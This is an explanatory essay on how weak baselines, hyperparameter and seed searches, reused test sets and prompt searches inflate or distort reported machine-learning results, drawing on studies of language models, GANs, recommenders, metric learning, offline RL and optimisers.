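Melis and colleagues also measured the effect of copying settings from one dataset to another, using a second collection of text called Wikitext-2. An LSTM with 10 million weights scored 83.2 on it with the settings they had tuned for the Penn Treebank and 69.1 with settings tuned for Wikitext-2 (lower is better). The tuned RHN scored 79.5, so it beat the LSTM with copied settings but lost to the tuned one by more than ten points. They report that earlier researchers had produced their Wikitext-2 results by copying settings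 in this way.

On a third dataset, the LSTM and the RHN tied and NAS was slightly behind. None of them matched the best published score, probably because Melis and colleagues trained for only about a tenth as long. They could not rule out that their set-up favoured LSTMs, but thought it more likely that the RHN gained less because its inventors had already tuned it well, which they call nearly unavoidable when developing a model.

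*Are GANs Created Equal?* (Lucic, Kurach and colleagues, 2017) made a similar comparison of image generators. A generative adversarial network, or GAN, trains two networks against each other, one to make images and the other to tell them from real ones. Lucic and colleagues tested seven kinds of GAN on four image collections, using the same architecture for nearly every GAN. They tried 100 random configurations of each GAN on each collection, then retrained the best one 50 times with different seeds.

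No GAN was consistently the best. On handwritten digits, WGAN GP had the worst score of the seven, 20.3 on a measure where lower is better, while the original 2014 GAN scored 6.8. On photographs of celebrities the order reversed, with WGAN GP scoring 30.0 and the original 55.0. The GANs did differ, sometimes by a lot, but a researcher who tested on only one dataset could easily have mistaken an advantage on that dataset for a general one. Lucic and colleagues also found that a "bad" GAN with a large tuning budget can outperform a "good" one with a small budget.

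The researchers chose the best configurations by comparing generated images with the test images, so the absolute scores are probably too good. But this applies to every GAN in the study and shouldn't favour any one of them by much.

In *Are We Really Making Much Progress?*, Ferrari Dacrema, Cremonesi and Jannach (2019) studied recommender systems, the programs that suggest films or products. They looked for every paper at four conference series between 2015 and 2018 that proposed a deep learning method for recommending a short list of items. They found 18, and could reproduce the results of 7 with reasonable effort. They then compared these 7 with simple methods, such as recommending what similar users had liked, and tested 35 configurations of each simple method.

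Six of the seven deep learning methods often did worse than a simple method. On one dataset, recommending the same list of most popular items to every user put the right item in the top five 54 percent of the time, compared with 42 percent for the neural method under test. The seventh method, Mult-VAE, beat the simple methods by 10 to 20 percent but did not consistently beat a well-tuned linear model.

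Most of the papers gave too little information about how the baselines were tuned. One paper used two baselines with the settings from their original papers, without adjusting those settings to the new data.

For most of the neural methods, Ferrari Dacrema and colleagues used the published settings without further tuning. The original papers had reported those settings as the best ones for the same datasets and code, so the neural methods had presumably already been tuned and were not at a disadvantage. The follow-up, *A Troubling Analysis of Reproducibility and Progress in Recommender Systems Research* (2019), describes most of the claimed advances as "phantom progress" and adds that almost none of the problems are specific to deep learning.

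A clear case of a bad number being copied from paper to paper comes from metric learning, which trains a network to place similar images close together, for example to find other photographs of the same species of bird. Researchers often reported that their new methods more than doubled the accuracy of the contrastive loss, a method from 2006. Musgrave, Belongie and Lim (2020), in *A Metric Learning Reality Check*, traced some of the low baseline scores to a 2016 paper. Its implementation of the contrastive loss used only a small part of the information in each batch. For another old method, the triplet loss, it set the margin (a hyperparameter that controls how far apart different kinds of image should end up) to 1, when the best value is around 0.1. Most later authors cited the low numbers instead of running the old methods themselves.

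Musgrave and colleagues gave 13 methods, plus a variant of one of them, 50 rounds of Bayesian optimisation each. They chose configurations on validation data, which many of the original researchers had not done, and trained the best configuration ten times. On photographs of birds, the 2006 method was the most accurate, at 68.1 percent. On cars, the best newer method reached 85.5 percent, compared with 81.8 for the 2006 method, and on products it reached 76.2 percent, compared with 73.1. These gains were far short of a doubling.

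Other differences helped the newer methods. In one widely cited 2017 paper, the new method used a network called ResNet50, while the competing methods used the older GoogleNet. Before any training on the bird photographs, ResNet50 already scored 48.7 percent, compared with 41.1 percent for GoogleNet.

These studies don't show what share of deep learning results would disappear in the same way. Researchers probably take on this kind of work in fields where they already suspect a problem, so language models, GANs and metric learning may be worse than average. Ferrari Dacrema and colleagues come closest to a proper sample because they searched whole conferences, but they covered only one narrow topic and could test only 7 of 18 methods.

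### JumpStart: a re-evaluation with 162,864 trained policies

*JumpStart Your Policy Learning with Lessons from 160,000 Training Runs* is a much larger comparison from 2026. It covers offline policy learning, in which an agent learns from recorded behaviour and can't try out actions while it trains. The team trained 162,864 policy networks on 114 datasets, half from simulated robots and half from Atari video games. They ran ten algorithms on the robot datasets and five of those on the Atari datasets. For most pairs of algorithm and dataset, they tried 200 configurations, chosen by random search and a model-based search similar to Bayesian optimisation. The work took nearly a million GPU hours.

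The team rescaled all returns so that 0 is the score of an agent acting at random and 1 is the average return in the recorded data. It then summarised each algorithm by its interquartile mean and its optimality gap. The interquartile mean is the average of the middle half of the scores, which keeps a few extreme results from dominating. The optimality gap is the average amount by which the scores fall short of 1.

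To see what tuning changed, the team also ran the original code of five algorithms on 49 of the robot datasets, with settings based on those their inventors had published. With these settings, BCQ, which keeps the agent's actions close to those in the data, was ahead of IQL, which evaluates only actions that appear in the data. After tuning, IQL was ahead on both measures.

Behaviour cloning, the simplest approach, in which a network learns to copy the recorded actions, also did better in the study than in earlier comparisons, which often put it near the bottom. After tuning, it ranked nearer the middle on the robot datasets, and two versions of it came first and second on Atari. The top version copies only the higher-scoring part of the data. However, the Atari data for each game came entirely from one well-trained agent, which is a good example to copy, so cloning's success there may have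 as much to do with the data as with the tuning.

The comparison with published settings doesn't show that the original papers ranked BCQ and IQL wrongly, because the inventors chose those settings for older data, such as the D4RL collection. The JumpStart team used D4RL's successor, Minari, which has newer versions of the simulated tasks and data that are not identical. According to the study's inventory, 28 of the 49 datasets appear to come from a collection that was never part of D4RL. Where a dataset had no published settings, the team followed the inventors' advice on tuning or used the settings for the most similar dataset. The "published" settings were therefore largely copied from one dataset to another.

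The two sides also differed in other ways. The tuned runs used different code, which can matter a lot, as the three TRPO programs showed. The team ran each original program with three seeds but summarised its own runs by averaging the best quarter of configurations, though this average closely matched fresh runs of a single good configuration. It found the good configurations by running each finished policy 100 times in the simulator. People who learn from recordings because live trials are dangerous couldn't tune that way.

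In another test the team kept the code the same and changed only the settings. It ran six algorithms on 25 environments in three ways:

| Settings | Interquartile mean | Optimality gap |
|---|---|---|
| The software library's defaults | 0.47 | 0.55 |
| New defaults, from what worked in other environments | 0.70 | 0.41 |
| Full tuning for each environment | 0.93 | 0.27 |

The team set each new default to the hyperparameter's median value in the best tenth of trials from the other environments. This recovered about half the benefit of full tuning without any trials in the new environment.

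This is better evidence that the settings themselves matter, because the gap can't come from the code. It also supports the idea that a baseline with borrowed settings can perform far below its best. These runs don't show how IQL and BCQ would compare on the data their inventors tuned them for.

CQL, another of the five methods, was last on the robot datasets even after tuning. The original CQL code with published settings scored about the same as the tuned version.

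A researcher who tuned every algorithm equally could still get a favourable ranking by choosing the datasets. The team drew thousands of random subsets from its 57 robot datasets and checked which algorithm won on each. With 12 datasets, the number in one well-known paper's robot evaluation, the winner differed from the overall winner on both measures in 24 percent of subsets. With 20 datasets, it differed in 15 percent. For each of three algorithms, the team could find a subset of 10 or 12 datasets on which that algorithm came first by a clear margin.

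The source of the recorded data also affected the algorithm rankings. The team grouped the robot datasets by whether they came from humans, trained agents, scripted controllers or a mixture, and compared the rankings between groups. The average agreement was about 0.17, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relation, compared with 0.26 for randomly formed groups of the same sizes. A ranking from one kind of recording therefore poorly predicts the ranking from another.

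### Understated baselines in language models and equation solving

Developers use reinforcement learning to improve language models' reasoning. The model attempts problems, and training makes rewarded answers more likely. In 2025, several groups reported large gains from surprisingly little information, such as a single training example or random rewards.

Chandak, Goel and Prabhu checked seven popular papers on these methods that year. Most of the papers reported a score before training that was well below the official score for the same model from Qwen, a widely used family of open models. In several cases the model scored lower after training than the original model did under a correct evaluation.

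The low baselines came from evaluation settings such as the wording of the prompt, the randomness of the model's word choice, and the method of extracting the final answer from the text. These are not strictly hyperparameters, since they are not set for training, but poor choices also make the baseline look worse. Training can teach a model to answer in the format the test expects, and the untrained model gets no such help. Chandak and colleagues say that better prompts and generation settings could produce the same gains without changing any weights.

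These comparisons couldn't separate the effect of reinforcement learning on language models from the effect of the evaluation settings, so they don't show that reinforcement learning has no effect. In *Mirage or Method?*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) examined similar claims, including the one about a single training example, and attributed the conflicting conclusions to differences in how well the starting model already suits the task.

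Weak baselines are also common in work on partial differential equations, which describe how quantities such as heat or air pressure change over space and time. Engineers normally solve these equations with numerical methods, and many researchers have claimed that neural networks can solve them faster. McGreivy and Hakim reviewed 76 papers with such claims in 2024 and found that 60 had underreported the performance of the numerical methods, according to *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (Stoltz, Taylor and Kumar, 2026).

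Numerical methods also have settings, including how finely they divide space and time. A solver set to be much more precise than the neural network will look slow, although a coarser setting might match the network's accuracy in less time. All 76 papers claimed that machine learning won, so the 79 percent figure applies to reported successes and not to all research on the topic.

### What counts as a fair tuning budget

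The obvious remedy is to give every method the same number of tries. The main objection is that this is unfair to methods with many hyperparameters, which have more combinations to search. Suppose a method does well only if each of its $k$ important hyperparameters falls in the best quarter of its range. A random configuration then succeeds with probability $0.25^k$, and the chance of at least one success in 50 tries is

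$$1 - (1 - 0.25^k)^{50}$$

| Important hyperparameters | Chance of finding a good configuration in 50 tries |
|---|---|
| 1 | over 99.9% |
| 2 | 96% |
| 3 | 55% |
| 4 | 18% |

A method with four important hyperparameters would probably look bad after 50 tries, though with 1,000 tries its chance would be 98 percent.

Lucic and colleagues accept that their study favors GANs with fewer hyperparameters. They consider this fair because practitioners face the same difficulty in finding good settings. Their reasoning holds for choosing a method on a limited budget, but not for judging whether a new idea can achieve more than an old one, because a method might be excellent but hard to tune. To judge that, researchers have to keep tuning both methods until further tries no longer change which one is ahead.

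The number of trials needed varies. In JumpStart's robot datasets, most of the improvement in scores came within the first 25 to 50 trials, but the ranking of the algorithms took longer to settle. On Atari, the ranking mostly settled within 10 to 25 trials, while the best scores kept rising. The study recommends 25 to 50 trials as a practical compromise. Melis and colleagues tuned only six or seven hyperparameters, but their tuner needed thousands of trials to converge.

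The objection is weaker than it seems from the number of hyperparameters, because most of them hardly matter. VQ-BeT, one of the robot algorithms in JumpStart, has 12 tuned hyperparameters, but in a typical environment the three most influential ones accounted for about 75 percent of the measured sensitivity. If all 12 had mattered equally, any three would have accounted for 25 percent. Random search suits this situation because researchers don't need to know in advance which hyperparameters matter.

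Giving two methods the same number of tries can still be unequal, because each try may take far more computing time for one than for the other. Ferrari Dacrema and colleagues note that tuning a neural recommender can take days or weeks even on a small dataset. If both methods got the same computing time instead, a simple, fast method might get hundreds of tries for every one that the neural method gets. Some researchers would call that unfair to the neural method, but a company with a fixed computing budget might think it the right comparison.

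The search space also matters. Fifty tries close to values that experts have refined for years are much more useful than fifty spread across a wide range of guesses. Researchers have reached opposite conclusions about Adam, a popular rule for updating weights, by searching different ranges. Lucic and colleagues chose not to search only near the recommended settings, partly because other people had already tuned several of the popular GANs. Giving every method the same number of tries near those settings would have favoured the established ones.

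If the best configurations cluster at the edges of a search space, better ones may lie outside it. The JumpStart team checked for this by comparing its top tenth of trials with all its trials, and found almost no difference for most algorithms. The largest difference was about five percentage points, for CQL, so its space may have been slightly too narrow.

Settings that nobody tunes can also favour one method over another. In their main experiment, Musgrave and colleagues searched the hyperparameters of each method but kept the batch size at 32 for all of them. When they raised it to 256 on the bird photographs, most results barely changed, but FastAP, which had been the worst, caught up with the rest.

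Researchers who lack the resources to tune every baseline could limit their own method to the same number of tries as the baselines. Tries on their own method are hard to count, though, because most authors test many configurations informally before the official search begins. Those early tests have already shaped the method, its default settings and the range of values that seems reasonable to search.

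## How picking the best of many runs inflates a score

Two teams that tune equally hard can both publish scores that are too high. Every score is partly luck, so the configuration that scores highest in a search is usually a fairly good one whose score was also raised by luck.

To separate the two, write the score from one run of configuration $i$ as

$$y_i = \mu_i + \varepsilon_i$$

where $\mu_i$ is the average score over many repeats and $\varepsilon_i$ is the luck of that run. If the averages differ a lot and the luck is small, the search finds a configuration that really is better, and anyone who uses it gets the benefit. The invented classifier whose accuracy ranged from 94 to 99 percent was like this. If all the averages are equal, there is nothing to find, but the search still produces a winner with an impressive score. Researchers can tell which has happened by retraining the winner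 with new seeds and scoring it on new data, because a real advantage will survive and a lucky one won't.

### How large the noise is

Bouthillier, Delaunay and colleagues (2021), in *Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks*, measured how much different sources of chance affect results on five deep learning tasks, including image classification, sentence classification and predicting which protein fragments bind to an immune molecule. For each task, they fixed reasonable hyperparameters, then varied one source of chance at a time, 200 times each.

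Redrawing the data, so that different examples fell into the training and test sets, caused the most variation in scores. Changing the starting weights generally caused less than half as much variance, and changing the order of the training examples had about the same effect. A source with half the variance still moves scores about 70 percent as far, because variance is the square of the standard deviation.

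They also repeated the hyperparameter search 20 times per method, with up to 200 trials each. The searches ended at different configurations with different scores, which added about as much variance on average as changing the starting weights did. The total noise on a task was about as large as the improvements that successive papers had reported on it.

Most of the effect of redrawing the data comes from the limited size of the test set. If a model has a probability $p$ of getting any one item right, its score on $n$ items has a standard deviation of

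$$s = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

For a model that is right 75 percent of the time, $s$ is about 1.4 percentage points on a test set of 1,000 items and about 0.4 points on a test set of 10,000. Bouthillier and colleagues found that this formula matched the variation they saw on their classification tasks.

Many researchers try to deal with noise by tuning once, retraining the winning configuration with several seeds and averaging the scores. This helps less than they might expect, because all the runs share one search and whatever luck it had. If $V$ is the variance of one run and $\rho$ is the correlation between runs, the variance of the average of $k$ runs is

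$$\frac{V}{k} + \frac{k-1}{k}\,\rho V$$

The first term shrinks as $k$ grows, but the second approaches $\rho V$. If $\rho$ were 0.2, 100 runs would be no better than five independent repeats, each with its own search. When only the starting weights changed, 100 runs were equivalent to about two independent repeats on the task where this helped most. Changing everything except the search, including the data split, worked much better, making 100 runs equivalent to between 2 and 100 repeats depending on the task. The 100 runs sharing one search took 21 hours of computing, against 1,070 hours for 100 full repeats.

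Comparing one run of each method was the worst approach. In simulations based on the measured noise, it produced a false winner about 10 percent of the time when there was no real advantage, and it missed about 75 percent of the improvements large enough to matter.

### Searching over seeds

In *torch.manual_seed(3407) is all you need*, Picard (2021) trained one small network 10,000 times on CIFAR-10, a collection of 60,000 small colour photographs in ten classes, changing only the seed between runs. Accuracy averaged 90.02 percent, with a standard deviation of 0.23 points, and ranged from 89.01 percent for the worst seed to 90.83 percent for the best.

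The gap of 1.82 points between the best and worst runs is larger than many published improvements. However, the best of the 10,000 seeds scored only 0.81 points above the average, and someone who tried ten seeds could expect their best to score about 0.35 points above it.

Picard also fine-tuned three networks already trained on large image collections, using 50 seeds for each. On ImageNet, a much larger benchmark of photographs, the best and worst seeds were 0.4 to 0.5 points apart, which Picard says is about what computer vision researchers treat as a significant improvement. These runs probably understate the variation because, for each network, only the last layer's starting weights differed between seeds. The CIFAR-10 runs were short and reached roughly the accuracy of 2016 models, so better networks might vary less. However, 500 longer runs showed no sign that the variation shrinks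 once training has converged.

Few researchers knowingly try thousands of seeds, but Picard points out that each small change to a model gives a new random outcome, even if the change itself does nothing. A researcher who keeps the changes that "helped" is therefore partly searching over seeds. The same thing happens across a field when thousands of teams submit similar models and reviewers favour the highest scores.

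Bethard (2022), in *We need to talk about random seeds*, argues that researchers should tune the seed like any other hyperparameter, and that the common practices of fixing one seed for replicability and varying only the seed to compare methods are risky. More than half of 85 recent papers on language processing contained risky uses of seeds. Tuning the seed makes sense for someone who needs one good model and chooses it on validation data. It is a poor way to show that a method is better, because the score from a lucky seed doesn't indicate what other users will get when they change the data or the code.

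### How much the best of several scores overstates the truth

Suppose a researcher tries $k$ configurations that are all equally good, with a true score of $\mu$, and each measured score has independent, normally distributed noise with standard deviation $s$. The best of the $k$ scores is below some value only if all of them are. If $\Phi(x)$ is the probability that a standard normal draw is below $x$, the probability that the best of $k$ draws is below $x$ is therefore $\Phi(x)^k$. The average of that distribution is

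$$E_k = \int_{-\infty}^{\infty} x \, k \, \varphi(x)\, \Phi(x)^{k-1} \, dx$$

where $\varphi$ is the bell curve itself. The expected best score is $\mu + E_k s$, so the selection bias is $E_k s$. For 10 configurations $E_k$ is 1.54 and for 30 it is 2.04. The table shows the bias for models whose true accuracy is 75 percent.

| Configurations tried | $E_k$ | Bias with 1,000 test items | Bias with 10,000 test items |
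|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 2.1 points | 0.7 points |
| 30 | 2.04 | 2.8 points | 0.9 points |
| 100 | 2.51 | 3.4 points | 1.1 points |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 4.4 points | 1.4 points |

If 30 configurations all had a true accuracy of 75 percent, the best score among them on a 1,000-item test set would average 77.8 percent. This bias grows more slowly as the number of tries increases, so going from 30 to 1,000 tries adds less than going from 1 to 30. The bias is inversely proportional to the square root of the test set's size, so ten times as many items cut it by about two thirds.

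The same kind of multiplication raises the chance of a false positive in p-hacking, but a researcher who picks the best of many runs keeps the highest score instead of the first significant result.

### Why shared test items shrink the bias

The calculation assumes that the scores are independent, but all the configurations answer the same test items. If the test set happens to contain many easy items, every score goes up together and no configuration gains an advantage. Luck affects which configuration wins only through the items on which the configurations disagree.

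If two equally accurate models disagree on a share $d$ of the items, meaning that exactly one of them is right, the noise that counts has a standard deviation of

$$s' = \sqrt{\frac{d}{2n}}$$

With independent errors at 75 percent accuracy, $d$ is 0.375 and $s'$ is the same 1.4 points as before. Mania, Miller and colleagues (2019), in *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse*, compared 66 ImageNet models and found that a typical pair agreed on 85 percent of the images, counting two wrong answers as agreement. Independent errors would have given 62 percent. Agreement of 85 percent makes $d$ 0.15, which lowers $s'$ to about 0.9 points on 1,000 items and the bias from 30 tries from 2.8 points to about 1.8.

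Configurations of a single network are often more alike than that. Mania and colleagues trained 320 versions of one network in a random hyperparameter search and found them far more similar than expected by chance. If 30 configurations agreed on 95 percent of the items, the bias would be about one point.

A second reason the bias in the table is too high for a real search is that real configurations differ in quality. Often only a few are good enough to win, so luck decides among those few instead of all 30.

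### Choosing on validation data

Picking the best run by its validation score avoids inflating the test score. But that run's validation score is still too high, and a noisy validation set can lead researchers to choose the wrong configuration.

Schneider, Bischl and Feurer (2025), in *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization*, separate these two problems. Meta-overfitting is the gap between the chosen configuration's validation error and its true error, and it is nearly harmless if nobody reports the validation error as the result. Overtuning happens when a search replaces its current best configuration with one that has a better validation score but is actually worse. Let $e_1, e_2, \ldots, e_t$ be the true errors of the successive best-so-far configurations. Then

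$$\text{relative overtuning} = \frac{e_t - \min(e_1, \ldots, e_t)}{e_1 - \min(e_1, \ldots, e_t)}$$

Suppose the first configuration has an error of 20 percent, a later one has 15 percent, and the final choice has 16 percent. The search lowered the error by five points and then raised it by one, so the relative overtuning is 0.2. If the final choice had an error of 21 percent, the relative overtuning would be 1.2, and the researcher would have done better to keep the first configuration.

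Schneider and colleagues calculated this for seven published collections of hyperparameter searches. In about 60 percent of searches, the final configuration was the best of those the search had selected at any point. Another 10 percent or so lost less than a tenth of the improvement over the first configuration, and about 20 percent lost between a tenth and all of it. In the remaining 10 percent, the final configuration was no better than the first.

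These percentages leave out the 38.5 percent of searches in which tuning barely improved the test score, since the ratio is meaningless when there is almost no gain to lose. They may also be slightly too high, because the researchers had to identify the best earlier configuration by its score on a finite test set. That score is also noisy, so some of the apparent loss is selection bias.

Overtuning varied widely between collections. One had almost none, while in two others it affected more than half of the searches and was severe in more than 15 percent. Small datasets were the main risk. In an analysis of 14,400 searches, each with 500 configurations, using 5,000 examples instead of 500 cut the odds of overtuning by nearly half. Repeated cross-validation, which uses each part of the data in turn for validation and averages the scores, reduced the odds by more than a third compared with a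 single validation set. Longer searches raised the odds, but the effect levelled off.

Overtuning is a real but usually small drawback of searching, and stopping early didn't help much in the tests. Schneider and colleagues suggest that stopping too soon may also mean missing configurations that are truly better.

### What happened to benchmarks that everyone reused

A fresh test set protects against this inflation, but benchmarks reuse the same one. Thousands of researchers have scored their models on the same images for years and built on whatever scored well. They also often tune directly on the test data. The public ImageNet benchmark, for example, uses its validation set as the test set.

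In theory, if researchers fix $k$ models in advance and test them on $n$ items, the largest error in their scores is of the order of $\sqrt{\log(k)/n}$. If they use each result to design the next model, it can be as large as about $\sqrt{k/n}$. For 1,000 models and 10,000 items, ignoring constants, the error could be as large as 32 points, instead of less than 3.

In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), Recht, Roelofs and colleagues tested whether scores had been inflated in this way. They built new test sets for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet by repeating the original collection and labelling procedures, then scored a decade's worth of models on them. Accuracy fell by 3 to 15 points on CIFAR-10 and 11 to 14 on ImageNet.

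The drop in accuracy on the new images doesn't fit the pattern that years of overfitting would produce. Later models had been through more rounds of tuning on the old images, so overfitting should have made them lose more accuracy on the new ones, but they lost less. Each extra point of accuracy on the old CIFAR-10 test set came with about 1.7 points on the new one, and on ImageNet with about 1.1. The order of the models hardly changed. Recht and colleagues concluded that the new images were slightly harder, and they could recover the original ImageNet scores almost exactly by keeping only the easiest images they had collected.

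The result is strong evidence that the long-term progress was real, but weaker evidence about small differences between models, because the new test sets measured accuracy only to within about a point. The top ImageNet model fell to third on the new images, and the fourth-place model, which had been 0.4 points behind, rose to first.

Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues, in *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning*, studied 120 classification competitions on Kaggle, a website where contestants try to predict hidden answers. During a competition, Kaggle shows contestants their scores on a public part of the test data, but it picks the winner using a private part they never see. If contestants had overfitted the public part, their private scores would be clearly lower than their public scores.

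The two scores were mostly very close, typically differing by less than one point of accuracy among the top entries. The exceptions usually had tiny test sets, such as one with 400 public and 100 private items, or test sets that the organisers had not split at random. However, contestants have a reason not to chase the public score, because they know the private one decides the prize. Researchers writing papers have no such reason, so they may chase test scores more.

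### Tuning 36,000 models on the test set

Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert (2026), in *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set*, measured the damage directly, in a study from October 2026. They used five benchmarks: MNIST-1D (a simplified version of the digit task), CIFAR-10 and three small language tasks. On each benchmark they tested eight models and repeated the following steps 30 times for each model:

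1. Draw a new training set at random and divide the leftover examples equally into a validation set and a test set.
2. Train 30 random configurations, one of whose hyperparameters is the seed.
3. Record every configuration's validation score and test score.
4. Choose one configuration by validation score and another by test score, and compare the test scores of the two.

The whole study involved training 36,000 models and used about 8,000 GPU hours. The difference in step 4 is the inflation from tuning on the test set, and it can't be negative. The table gives averages over the eight models, in percentage points.

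| Benchmark | Test items | Inflation | Standard deviation between runs | Models that overtook another when only they tuned on the test set | Models that overtook another when all did |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST-1D | 736 | 1.1 | 2.2 | 3 of 8 | 0 of 8 |
| CIFAR-10 | 11,040 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 1 of 8 | 0 of 8 |
| RTE (does one sentence imply another?) | 509 | 1.8 | 2.3 | 5 of 8 | 0 of 8 |
| MRPC (do two sentences mean the same?) | 750 | 1.3 | 1.3 | 5 of 8 | 1 of 8 |
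| CoLA (is a sentence grammatical?) | 1,763 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 4 of 8 | 1 of 8 |

All 40 combinations of model and benchmark showed some inflation, but in 35 of them it was smaller than the standard deviation between runs. The inflation was also well below the amount predicted by the formula for independent noise, about 4.2 points for RTE and 0.5 for CIFAR-10. In 48 percent of the CIFAR-10 runs and 41 percent of the MNIST-1D runs, there was no inflation because both ways of choosing gave the same test score, nearly always by picking the same configuration.

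When every model was tuned on the test set, and so had the same advantage, the ranking barely changed. Only 2 of 40 models overtook another, and the best model on each benchmark stayed the best. The two pairs that swapped places had been 0.30 points apart on MRPC and 0.14 points apart on CoLA, far less than the variation between runs.

But when one model at a time was tuned on the test set and its rivals were tuned on validation data, 18 of 40 models overtook at least one rival. BERT, a widely used language model, ranked fifth on RTE with 67.9 percent when it was tuned on validation data. Tuning it on the test set raised its score to 69.6 percent, enough to pass two rivals.

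Comparing the inflation with the standard deviation between runs makes the inflation look milder than it is. Random variation averages out over repeated runs, but inflation always raises the score, so no number of repeats removes it. Researchers also publish improvements of one or two points on small benchmarks, which is about the size of the inflation on RTE and MRPC.

Fregonara and colleagues also scored the chosen CIFAR-10 models on the new images that Recht's group had collected. The models tuned on the test set averaged 86.12 percent, and those tuned on validation data averaged 86.16 percent. Tuning on the test set had therefore raised the original test score without making the models better or noticeably worse.

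Fregonara and colleagues don't recommend tuning on the test set, but they argue that researchers who have to compare their model with published ones tuned that way can reasonably do the same if they disclose it. BERT and its successor RoBERTa are among the models whose developers selected runs using the same data on which they reported results.

The experiment has several limits. Random search doesn't use earlier results to choose the next configuration, so a researcher who adjusts the model by hand after seeing the scores could fit the test set more closely. Each search tried only 30 configurations. One repeat with 100 tries and larger data splits also found a small gap, but it covered a single model. All the tasks were small classification tasks. The CIFAR-10 models were too far apart for their stable ranking to be very informative, as Fregonara and colleagues acknowledge. Every model had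 the same budget, so the results don't cover a comparison in which one side tries ten times as many configurations on the test set as the other.

### Searching for prompts in language model evaluation

People who use large language models now search over prompts, example answers and other instructions as well as training settings. Many of these searches are adaptive, meaning that software tries several prompts on benchmark questions, revises the better ones and tries again. Several 2026 papers call the resulting score inflation the winner's curse, a term from auctions, where the highest bidder tends to be whoever overestimated the prize the most. *SOTA or Luck?* (2026), for instance, applies the idea to the top of language model leaderboards.

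Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*, tested 11 open models on mathematics and law questions from MMLU-Pro, a hard multiple-choice benchmark. They let two kinds of software search for prompts, random search and a tool called DSPy, and then compared ways of reporting the result. They also propose a correction, SIREN, which works as follows:

1. Finish the search and freeze a shortlist of prompts.
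2. Take a pool of questions that the search never used and split it in half at random.
3. Score the shortlist on one half and give each prompt a weight that rises with its score.
4. Calculate the weighted average score on the other half.
5. Repeat with new splits (ten in the main tests) and average the results.
6. Estimate the uncertainty by randomly reweighting the questions, without running the search again.

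The table shows how many percentage points the results of two simpler methods were above the reference score that SIREN is meant to estimate. One method takes the best prompt's score on the whole pool. The other picks the prompt that scores best on half of the pool, scores it on the other half, and averages those second scores over many splits.

| Questions and search method | Best score on the same questions | Choose on one half, score on the other |
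|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, random search | +3.1 | +2.3 |
| Mathematics, DSPy | +1.4 | +0.7 |
| Law, random search | +1.9 | +1.2 |
| Law, DSPy | +1.0 | +0.1 |

The second method keeps choosing and scoring separate and still comes out above the reference, so the first column isn't all inflation. The difference between the columns is a better estimate of the inflation from reusing questions, and it is between 0.7 and 0.9 points in every row.

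The rest arises because SIREN measures something close to the average of the shortlist, whereas most people would use the best prompt they found. Its weights are so even that a prompt with 35 percent accuracy gets only about 10 percent more weight than one with 25 percent. Zhang and colleagues chose smooth weights because their confidence intervals are less reliable when the method picks the top prompt and several prompts are nearly tied. The intervals then contained the right value as little as 89.8 percent of the time, against 93.7 to 96.0 percent with smooth weights. Someone who plans to use only the winning prompt might prefer the simpler method of choosing on one half of the data and scoring on the other.

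SIREN's guarantees also cover only the frozen shortlist, not how much the result would change if someone reran the whole search. Bouthillier and colleagues found that this variation is as large as the variation from the starting weights.

The inflation can be much larger when the search uses few questions. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) examines systems that repeatedly propose new versions of themselves and keep those that score well. After 19 rounds, the gain measured on the questions used to select versions was too high by an average of 10.8 points with 16 questions, 6.1 with 64 and 1.8 with 256.

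One correction shrinks each measured gain according to how much of it is likely to be real. It needs no extra questions and removes most of the average error, but with 16 questions the corrected gains could still be off by −8.5 to +5.8 points, depending on the set-up. The alternative is to set some questions aside and use them only to score the first and last versions.

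## Careful searches that reach opposite conclusions

Two teams can tune equally hard, repeat every run with new seeds and score the winners on fresh data, and still disagree about which of two methods is better because they searched different configurations. Cooper, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Hyperparameter Optimization Is Deceiving Us, and How to Stop It*, call this hyperparameter deception, whether or not anyone intends it. A comparison is deceptive if one search would lead researchers to conclude that the first algorithm outperforms the second, and another search would lead them to conclude the opposite.

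### Gradient descent against Adam

Their main example concerns optimisers, the rules for updating the weights during training. Plain gradient descent, usually called SGD, moves a weight by the learning rate times the slope of the loss. Momentum, also called Heavy Ball, replaces the latest slope with $m$, a running average of recent slopes. Adam also divides by the typical size of those slopes:

$$w \leftarrow w - \eta\,\frac{m}{\sqrt{v} + \epsilon}$$

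Here $\eta$ is the learning rate, $v$ is a running average of the squared slopes, and $\epsilon$ is a constant, normally $10^{-8}$, that prevents division by zero. Because of the division, weights with tiny slopes move about as far as weights with large ones. Adaptive optimisers, which also include RMSProp, rescale their steps in this way.

Wilson, Roelofs and colleagues (2017), in *The Marginal Value of Adaptive Gradient Methods in Machine Learning*, argued that adaptive optimisers produce networks that do worse on new data. On a problem they constructed, SGD made no errors on new examples, while adaptive methods did barely better than chance. On CIFAR-10, one of the four real tasks they tested, SGD reached a test error of 7.65 percent (± 0.14), while the best adaptive method, RMSProp, reached 9.60 percent (± 0.19).

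Wilson and colleagues searched carefully. They tuned the learning rate and how it fell during training, because they had found that these two hyperparameters mattered most, and left the rest, including $\epsilon$, at their default values. They started with five learning rates for each optimiser, and if the best one was at the edge of the grid, they added more until the best was in the middle. They ran each experiment from five random starting points.

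Choi, Shallue and colleagues (2019), in *On Empirical Comparisons of Optimizers for Deep Learning*, ran the same code. When they searched only the learning rate, RMSProp and Adam again did worse. When they also searched $\epsilon$ and the strength of the momentum, all four optimisers they tested reached nearly the same test error. For this wider search, they ran 24 trials per optimiser to set the ranges and 16 more for the final search.

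The formula for Adam explains the change. If $\epsilon$ is much larger than $\sqrt{v}$, the denominator is practically equal to $\epsilon$, and the update becomes

$$w \leftarrow w - \frac{\eta}{\epsilon}\,m$$

which is momentum with a learning rate of $\eta/\epsilon$. A search that allows huge values of $\epsilon$ therefore includes momentum as a special case, and a fully tuned Adam can't do worse than momentum. The learning rate has to rise along with $\epsilon$, or the steps become too small to train the network, so Choi and colleagues searched over the ratio $\eta/\epsilon$. For this task they settled on values of $\epsilon$ between $10^6$ and $10^{10}$, at least 14 orders of magnitude above the default.

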